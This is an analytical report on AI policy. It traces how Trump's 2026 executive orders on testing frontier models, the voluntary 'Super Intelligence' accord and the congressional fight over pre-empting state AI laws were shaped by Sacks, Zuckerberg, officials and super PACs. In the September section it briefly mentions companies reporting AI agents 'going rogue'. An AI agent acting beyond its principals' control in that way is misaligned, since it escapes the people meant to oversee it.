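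Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the seven-page draft, which Politico later published, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to run the tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the plan. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went further and suggested that the government license AI models as it does drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

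Trump called off the signing on the morning of 21 May, while executives were on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

Every detailed account includes Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still had influence with him. Politico reported that he phoned Trump that morning, which surprised White House staff. The Washington Post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*, reported that three officials who worked on the order had briefed Sacks that week, and that he had told them he could live with it. The three were the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the staff secretary Will Scharf and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary tests would work like licences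 in practice, and that a later president could make them compulsory.

The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is much weaker. The Post reported that they and Sacks convinced Trump not to sign in last-minute calls. Semafor also named all three, and added that they had won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Hassett, the council's director, had only just proposed something much stricter. But Musk called the story false and wrote that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which carried an Agence France-Presse report. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg.

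Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Both this report and the denials could be true if Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him on Thursday after he had made up his mind. Both men had a motive for their denials, since testing was popular with voters. Musk's denial is still better evidence than a routine one, because he made a specific claim that a phone record could contradict. Contact with Trump that week also proves little by itself, since technology executives had accompanied him to a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before, according to Fortune (2026).

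### Did Sacks change the president's mind?

Either Trump would have signed the order on 21 May if Sacks had not called, which would make the call decisive, or he would have refused anyway. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Probability if the call was decisive | Probability if he would have refused anyway | Likelihood ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff went ahead with the ceremony until that morning | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
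| Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.2 to 3 |
| An insider told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

If Trump had disliked the order all along, his staff would probably have found out before they invited the guests, though he does surprise them. He would also have been less likely to sign nearly the same text in June. A small concession to Sacks could explain why he did. The insider's remark suggests that Trump did dislike the order, but the insider also dismissed it as something "doomers wanted" and may have preferred to present the cancellation as Trump's own idea.

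If we start from even odds, the central values give about a 71 percent chance (odds of 2.4 to 1) that the call was decisive. The extremes of the ranges give 38 and 89 percent. The case for the call is stronger than the case that industry's campaign decided the SB 1047 veto, mainly because the event was already on the calendar.

### What changed in twelve days

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross pushed to revive the order, according to aides quoted in *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Trump discussed it with staff and Sacks on 1 June and signed it the next day, this time without a ceremony. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

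In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency would decide which models had hacking abilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on the framework cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits.

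Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits much of this to Sacks. One source said that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on licensing, and that Sacks had won the shorter review, kept the framework voluntary and limited it to advanced models. But the May draft already contained the ban on licensing, according to Agence France-Presse, and CSIS notes that the framework was already voluntary. CSIS compared the leaked draft with the signed order and found them largely similar, except that the review was cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks may have won the other points in earlier drafts, but his gain over the text that Trump refused to sign was the shorter review.

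The press had reported that technology companies wanted only 14 days. By the formula for preference attainment, they score

$$(90 - 14) - (30 - 14) = 60$$

out of a possible 76. The true gain may be smaller. Agence France-Presse described the 90 days as running up to a model's *public* release, whereas the 30 days run up to its release to trusted partners, who may have it for months before the public does. If the draft used the later date, the government could end up with a model for about as long before the public gets it.

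The influence of Bessent and Wiles is clearer in the text. The order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, a job that would normally go to the government's cybersecurity agencies, and requires the officials designing the framework to consult the White House chief of staff. A technology industry source had complained to Axios in May about the Treasury's role in the earlier draft, so Bessent kept that role through the cancellation. These clauses are better evidence than most insider quotations because anyone can check them and they are hard to explain without his involvement.

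Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift, while CSIS concluded that worries about Mythos had done very little to alter the administration's approach. Cameron compared the order with 2025 policy, while CSIS gave more weight to the May draft and to the testing agreements most big developers already had. Sacks publicly welcomed the order. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he stressed that it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime.

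### Licensing by another name

Within two weeks, the administration was doing something very close to licensing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled the models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Bessent it was concerned about Anthropic's safety. By the end of June, the administration was also deciding who got first access to OpenAI's latest model.

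This is evidence against the idea that Sacks and his friends controlled the policy. He had warned against this outcome, and the order he praised contained language against it. But that language covers only the section on voluntary reviews, and Lutnick used a different power. Axios describes Sacks as stepping back from daily involvement by then, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave the White House. Sacks's access to the president had helped him stop the president from signing an order, but it was less useful against a cabinet secretary who could act by letter.

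Access to officials also did not protect Anthropic. Amodei had met Wiles and Bessent in April, and his company had supported the May draft, yet it was treated more harshly than any other developer. Other companies became cautious, and according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, industry representatives were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it responded with more export controls. If companies kept quiet out of fear, a low level of visible lobbying that summer would not mean that they were satisfied.

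### The regulator that stalled

Officials next considered something more permanent. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, says Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on Finra. Brokerage firms fund Finra, which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg cites people familiar with the matter but doesn't say how many.

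Several people proposed the idea. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that he proposed it in April and that Google published a version in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out his own plan in July, in the same week as the Bloomberg report, and was about to lobby for it in Washington. Given these dates, Google could have influenced Bessent. But Bessent spent his career in finance, where Finra is well known, and could easily have thought of the idea himself, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

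The draft order to create the regulator circulated inside the administration that summer and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen the draft. In August, officials finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which cites one official.

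Industry pressure does not obviously explain the stall, because Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had all praised Hassabis's plan, and the treasury secretary wanted something similar. Sacks plausibly opposed it, since he had complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models. Quarrels between agencies are just as plausible a cause, because Cairncross already thought the Treasury had become too involved. If the draft never reached Trump, then he did not refuse it, and whoever held it back exercised agenda control.

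### Who wrote the September accord

By September the pressure to act had grown. Companies were reporting more cases of AI agents going rogue, and Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for slowing down or giving safety measures time to catch up. Senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump hosted the heads of the main companies for lunch, promised to "never stifle" the technology, and announced a voluntary agreement.

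The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls on developers to adopt four layers of safety controls, including internal and external reviews, but sets no penalties or timetable. Trump described the result as "self-policing". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution". Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In the separate executive order, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

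*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported where the accord came from. According to *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Semafor had one source and two others who confirmed the account, and Politico then confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. On this account, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

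The two outlets had between five and eight sources in all, depending on how many spoke to both. That is good for a White House story, though the sources probably had motives. Someone at Meta might want Zuckerberg to look like the industry's leader, and a rival might want the accord to look like Meta's work and therefore weak. Meta's response is stronger evidence. In May it promptly disputed the report that Zuckerberg had stopped the order, but in September it declined to comment to Politico. It would probably have denied the September story too if it were false.

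Zuckerberg drafted the accord, but that doesn't mean he decided the policy. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also shaped the text, and the idea may have come partly from Johnson. Trump had preferred voluntary measures since at least May, so he would probably have ended up with a similar promise without Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg brought a page that everyone could sign that day, while officials who had been meeting for months had nothing ready that Trump would accept. He and Huang had played down the danger of runaway AI, and the accord contains nothing like the slowdown that Amodei had called for. The plan for a regulator had stalled weeks before Zuckerberg's draft, but the draft gave Trump an easy reason not to return to it.

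### Two missing signatures

Nadella and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, both came to the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. This may not have been a protest. Both companies had a few days at most to consider the text, and legal review at large companies is slow. Bezos also no longer runs Amazon and may not have had the authority to sign for it. Nadella's earlier praise for Hassabis's plan for outside experts to review models is slight evidence that he found the accord too weak.

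The missing signatures count against the explanation that Trump pressured his guests into the accord, because Microsoft and Amazon sell a great deal to the federal government and would have been among the easiest companies to pressure. The missing signatures also weaken Zuckerberg's description of the text as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", since he got the president to adopt it within about a week but couldn't get two of the largest companies in the room to sign. Signing makes little practical difference, since a company that signs and then ignores the accord faces no penalty.

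### Events or access?

New AI abilities best explain why the administration turned to reviewing models. Executives had easy access to Trump throughout 2025, and he stayed hands-off. The drafts began after Mythos, and almost all of the June order concerns hacking. The export controls followed the release of stronger models. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, set off a fall in AI-related shares and led officials to speed up their work in July.

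Sacks stepped down in late March and Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so the timing alone doesn't establish whether the new model or the departure of the order's likeliest opponent led to the order. The order's content suggests it was the model. If Sacks's departure had been enough, officials could also have revived Biden's other ideas, such as those on discrimination or consumer protection, and they didn't.

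Danger alone can't explain which companies the administration restricted. Kahn notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, but that the government didn't scrutinise OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon could explain the difference, and so could its own warnings, since officials may agree with a company that calls its model too dangerous to release. OpenAI faced restrictions a month later, which makes favouritism a weaker explanation than it seemed in May.

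The influence of public opinion is hard to test because opinion pushed in the same direction all year. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. In the week Trump cancelled the order, more than 60 of his loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking for tests and approval. Public opinion therefore can't explain the cancellation, but it may help explain why he signed something 12 days later. Bloomberg reported that Wiles usually joins policy debates only when they become politically risky for the president, and she had joined this one.

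Access to the president explains the form the measures took much better than why they were adopted. Sacks probably delayed the first order and shortened the review, and Zuckerberg supplied the text of the accord, but neither stopped the administration from acting when a new model alarmed it. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the administration called off a meeting of a White House technology panel in early November. The cancellation does not show that the executives had lost influence, because they could reach the president by telephone and had little need for a panel.

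### On whose word?

White House officials often talk to reporters to win arguments with one another. One told Axios in May that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space". The officials who drafted the May order had a particular reason to stress that Sacks had approved it and then changed his mind, because otherwise they had failed to find out what the president thought.

Counting articles exaggerates the evidence because some share a source. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) and The Daily Beast both describe three camps among Trump's staff, but both rely on the same Politico article, which cites two unnamed senior officials. Politico, the Post and Semafor probably had at least partly different informants, because Politico's story was about Sacks alone, while the Post added Musk and Zuckerberg and Semafor added the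 vice president's staff. This strengthens the one point they share, Sacks's involvement.

| Claim | Source of the claim | Independent accounts | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks urged Trump not to sign in May | Unnamed people, in Politico, the Post, Axios and Semafor | Probably two or more | He publicly praised the June order's ban on licensing |
| Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump | Unnamed people, in the Post and Semafor | One or two | Musk and Meta deny it |
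| Sacks won the 30-day limit | One person, in Axios | One | The text confirms the cut but not the cause |
| Wiles led the push to revive the order | Unnamed aides | One or two | The June order gives her a role |
| Bessent helped to design a regulator | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg | One | His Treasury role in the June order |
| Zuckerberg drafted the accord | Five to eight people, in Semafor and Politico | Two | Meta did not deny it to Politico |

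### What the archives may show

An executive order leaves less of a public record than a bill. California printed every version of SB 1047, and committee staff listed the bill's supporters and opponents. Nobody has to publish the drafts of an order, and the May draft is public only because someone leaked it. Lobbying disclosures are also less useful for tracing influence on orders. Federal law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who phones the president once doesn't have to report it.

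Several departments should have dated versions of the 2026 drafts, because the Justice Department normally reviews draft orders for legality and agencies comment on them. Journalists can already request these under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations for 25 years. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request White House papers until five years after a president leaves office, which for this term means January 2034. Trump can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years, until January 2041.

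The archives will be least useful on the 2025 revocation, because campaigns and transition teams are private bodies that don't have to hand over their papers. Public records may never show who put the promise into the Iowa speech. The White House phone log for 21 May 2026 should be more useful, because it could show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after he cancelled the ceremony, as long as they didn't call his mobile phone.

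## Who shaped the fight in Congress over blocking state AI laws

Republican leaders, the White House and the largest technology companies have been trying since May 2025 to get Congress to block state AI laws, without success. They came closest in the summer of 2025, with a ten-year block in President Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the block. Despite that margin, it was probably within a few votes of surviving the day before. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a weaker version on Sunday 29 June and abandoned it on Monday night, and her change of mind most likely decided the result.

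| Date | Attempt | What it would do to the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Stop them enforcing AI laws for ten years | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Senate version | Tie broadband money to a ten-year pause | Replaced by a compromise |
| 29 June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Five-year pause with exceptions | Collapsed the next day |
| November 2025 | Defence bill | Stop them enforcing AI laws | Dropped without a vote |
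| December 2025 | Executive order | Threaten lawsuits and loss of funds | Signed, but states kept legislating |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year block on laws about developing models | Rewritten |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override their rules on catastrophic risk | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override their AI laws | Not passed |

### The weekend before the vote

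The House passed its ten-year ban by a single vote, as part of a bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. The House vote is therefore poor evidence that a majority wanted the ban.

The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the pause count as a budget provision by tying it to federal broadband grants. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted his version, according to Inside Privacy. But the link to broadband grants gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios (2025), advocacy groups warned states that they could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in new money.

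By then, state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the pause. It was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and, as The Markup (2025) notes, Democrats were united against the pause, so Cruz could lose at most three Republican votes. Blackburn was the loudest Republican critic. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and the use of people's likenesses. But states would have to show that the exempted laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and the deal had collapsed by Monday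 night. Blackburn, working with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted early on Tuesday.

Cruz, who wrote the provision, voted for the amendment too. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to a report in *The Hill* quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. So the 99 senators who voted for the amendment include an unknown number who would have kept the provision if it could have passed. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted no, opposed the whole budget bill, so his vote may not show support for the pause.

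Cruz's behaviour is better evidence of how close the contest was. On Sunday he halved the length of the pause and accepted exceptions, which he had little reason to do if he already had 50 votes without Blackburn. If the probability of his making such an offer was 0.8 if he needed her and 0.2 if he didn't, the likelihood ratio is 4. Starting from even odds, that makes it 80 percent likely that he needed her, or at least thought he did. He also gave up as soon as she withdrew her support. The head of the children's group Common Sense Media told Brown and O'Brien of the Associated Press that hours before the vote the moratorium looked as if it might survive. He had campaigned against it and had reason to make the victory sound dramatic, but his account fits what Cruz did.

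Blackburn may not have been the fourth Republican in a strict count, since Josh Hawley of Missouri had also promised to try to remove the pause and others had doubts. She mattered particularly because she had negotiated the compromise, so colleagues who wanted to support it could point to her. Once she called it unacceptable, undecided Republicans had no reason to defend it on her behalf.

### What changed Blackburn's mind

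The governors and attorneys general had objected before Blackburn made the deal on Sunday, so their letters can help explain why she opposed the original pause, but not why she gave up the compromise on Monday. The same is true of her own ambitions and her state's interests, which she already knew when she made the deal. She announced a run for governor that August, and Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

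On Monday, groups began objecting to the text. According to Axios, they said a loophole would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. Blackburn made much the same complaint that night, saying the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". This is fairly strong evidence that the groups influenced her, because she had accepted the same wording a day earlier and so probably had not seen the problem or had not thought it serious.

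Her third word, "conservatives", suggests pressure from activists around Steve Bannon, who were urging their audience to call Republican senators. Child-safety groups and conservative activists were pressing her during the same hours, so the timing doesn't show which of them influenced her. Her office's call logs for 30 June, or a dated staff memo on the loophole, might show this.

Cruz said that "outside interests" had opposed the deal. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he named China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, and left out the Republican governors and attorneys general. The winners and losers agree that outside groups broke the deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than usual because the groups get credit for the outcome and Cruz gets an excuse.

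### A change of venue

People who lose in one institution often take the same demand to another where fewer people have to agree, which political scientists call a change of venue. The supporters of the pause first tried a different route through Congress. In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating the idea again. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, and party leaders settle the final text in private, so opponents would have had no easy chance to force a separate vote as Blackburn had. Scalise gave up in early December. This second defeat left no roll call, but it may be better evidence of the real balance of opinion than the 99 to 1 vote.

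On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override the states.

The order looks like a continuation of the same campaign. Sacks and Kratsios had supported the failed pause, and the order used broadband money to put pressure on states, as Cruz had tried to do. A draft leaked in November, but the White House held it back while Scalise was still trying to block state laws through Congress. Trump might have acted anyway, since his July 2025 AI plan had already proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But he published that plan three weeks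 after the Senate vote, so it could also have been a response to the defeat.

The supporters no longer needed Blackburn once they turned from Congress to an executive order, but the order was a much weaker instrument because it couldn't cancel state laws. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

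The White House had more success in a Republican state. Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill in Utah's House on the most advanced AI models. The administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably still mattered because Republican legislators care what a Republican president thinks of them. However, bills often die in a second chamber without any such letter. Defying the White House did not end Fiefia's career, as he then beat a sitting senator and will join the chamber that stopped his bill.

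### The drafts of 2026

In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws without offering the states anything in return. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered an exchange in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for the developers of the most advanced models and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An explanatory note from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists two California laws the draft would have affected. It would have overridden one that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, sound and video.

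Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft bill (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it, recommending a version that would override fewer state laws.

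The two sponsors introduced a bill close to that, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. It would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks the federal framework covers, and leave states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Developers would face independent assessments and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders when a catastrophe was imminent.

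Trahan's office says the narrowing answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft and now supports the bill. This is better evidence of influence than most of the record on Congress, because Public Knowledge objected between two dated texts and changed sides when it got what it had asked for. It resembles Anthropic's bargain with Scott Wiener over SB 1047. But Trahan's office has an interest in showing that it listens, and LawAI had asked for the same change, so Public Knowledge can't take sole credit for it.

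The change was also smaller than it seems. The state laws that the FRONTIER Act would still override are those on catastrophic risk, the main subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Child-safety laws, the subject of Blackburn's fight with Cruz, were already hard to attack by then because Trump had exempted them in his December instructions for a federal law. Public Knowledge helped to protect many state laws, but the advocates of state rules for the biggest developers gained little. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

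Senate negotiators working on another draft in September wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders at the same time for a vote on their own AI bill.

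### One standard or fifty

Supporters of a national standard argue that a company selling one model across the country shouldn't have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute defended the Cruz–Blackburn compromise as an answer to a "patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws" (R Street Institute, *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*). Most of these were only proposed bills, and the great majority never became law. The argument is stronger when applied to small companies. Trahan's office points out that California's law on training data has no size threshold, so it covers a start-up or an open-source developer as well as OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties only on developers that spend heavily on AI research. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supports it as a replacement for what he calls a "fifty-state patchwork",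 in a statement published by Representative Obernolte's office.

Opponents reply that the states are the only governments that have acted. Public Citizen objected that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, listed what states already do about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. She and Blackburn both wanted a federal framework, and Blackburn said that states had to stay free to act until Congress passed one. Many on both sides would therefore accept a single standard, but they disagree about whether Congress may remove the state laws before replacing them with something as strong.

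State AI laws also differ less than critics of the patchwork suggest, at least for the largest models, because New York copied most of its law from California. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 are a better example of a real difference between states. A developer might reasonably prefer one federal audit to several state ones. It might equally prefer a federal law with no audits, and it would make the same argument against a patchwork in either case.

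### Money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 investors and executives who wanted a national standard launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The launch came too late to affect the Senate vote and may have been a response to it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, on condition that the group didn't spend the money on elections.

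AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The Intercept's count of their combined spending is slightly lower, at $21.3 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

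Leading the Future can claim that its target lost, but the winner holds similar views on AI. Money alone doesn't explain the result, because Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Whether Leading the Future gained anything depends on the purpose of its spending. Sledge describes its model as the one crypto companies used in 2024, when they built a large fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted rules they disliked. On that theory, the spending was meant to deter other legislators from sponsoring bills like the RAISE Act, and it would hardly matter who won the seat.

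In the general election Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, where wins are almost no evidence of influence. If the money raises a candidate's probability of winning from 0.97 to 0.98, its effect on Dahl's measure is only 0.01, but the super PAC can still advertise a nearly perfect record. In its largest bet on a competitive race, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners.

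The losses don't prove that the money was useless, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that night and many of those Republicans would have lost even without AI companies' money. They are better evidence of a possible backlash. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Andrews evidently thought it useful to tie her opponent to the industry. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, which suggests that the super PACs feared their support would hurt candidates. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

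The disclosures may also be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising The Intercept's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

### Did legislators change course in advance?

If the money worked by scaring legislators, those whom nobody attacked should have dropped bills, withdrawn as cosponsors or softened their drafts after they saw what happened to Bores. An investigator could test this by comparing members who expected a close primary with members who didn't, before and after June 2026. The first group should have retreated more.

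Nothing so visible happened in Congress. A month after Bores lost, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a bill with outside assessments and large fines, and in September senators were discussing a bill that included a power to block models. This counts against a strong version of the fear explanation but doesn't rule out a weaker one, because both bills would also override state laws, as Leading the Future wanted. Each network got part of its programme into both bills. Legislators may have been balancing the two networks, or they may have noticed that a compromise between the parties needs something for each.

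Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, thinks money decides everything. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as writing that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". He is leaving the House, so he has less reason than most members to flatter donors or party leaders, but he gives no example of a member who changed a vote because of money.

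After the election, legislators were visibly anticipating how voters would react. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combines two subjects, and some of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, then wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan on AI safety and calling for outside evaluations and a new committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied within days with a plan containing both, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He may well have already held these views, but the contest gave him a reason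 to publish them.

### Where the bills stand

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The pending bills include the FRONTIER Act and several older ones that Legisletter tracks. Don Beyer's GUARDRAILS Act, which has 34 cosponsors, would undo Trump's December order, and Markey's bill would stop agencies from spending money on it. Michael Baumgartner's bill would impose one national standard.

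Democrats will control both houses from January, and their Senate majority leader will choose which bills reach the floor. By Hickenlooper's count, the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, at least four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats who want federal safety rules will therefore need Republican votes, and the obvious concession to offer is a limit on state laws. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, the patchwork of state laws will probably survive the election, but a federal standard has become possible.

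The talks on such a bargain may leave little record. In 2023, when Schumer last led a majority, he organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected at the time, as did Encode Justice, later a sponsor of SB 1047. They are now asking the next leader to conduct the Senate's work on AI in public.

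## How to find influence that leaves no open conflict

SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the fight over state AI laws left good records because people objected in public. If companies get their best results by preventing disputes, famous fights like these are a biased sample. Suppose companies dislike 100 possible AI rules, officials quietly drop 60 for fear of the companies' reaction, and the companies win 16 of the 40 public fights over the rest. Someone who studies only the fights will conclude that companies win 40 percent of the time, although they got their way on 76 of the 100 rules.

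It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, which is to credit industry with every abandoned bill and so greatly overstate its influence. Most proposals die for mundane reasons. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and Congress passed almost none of them.

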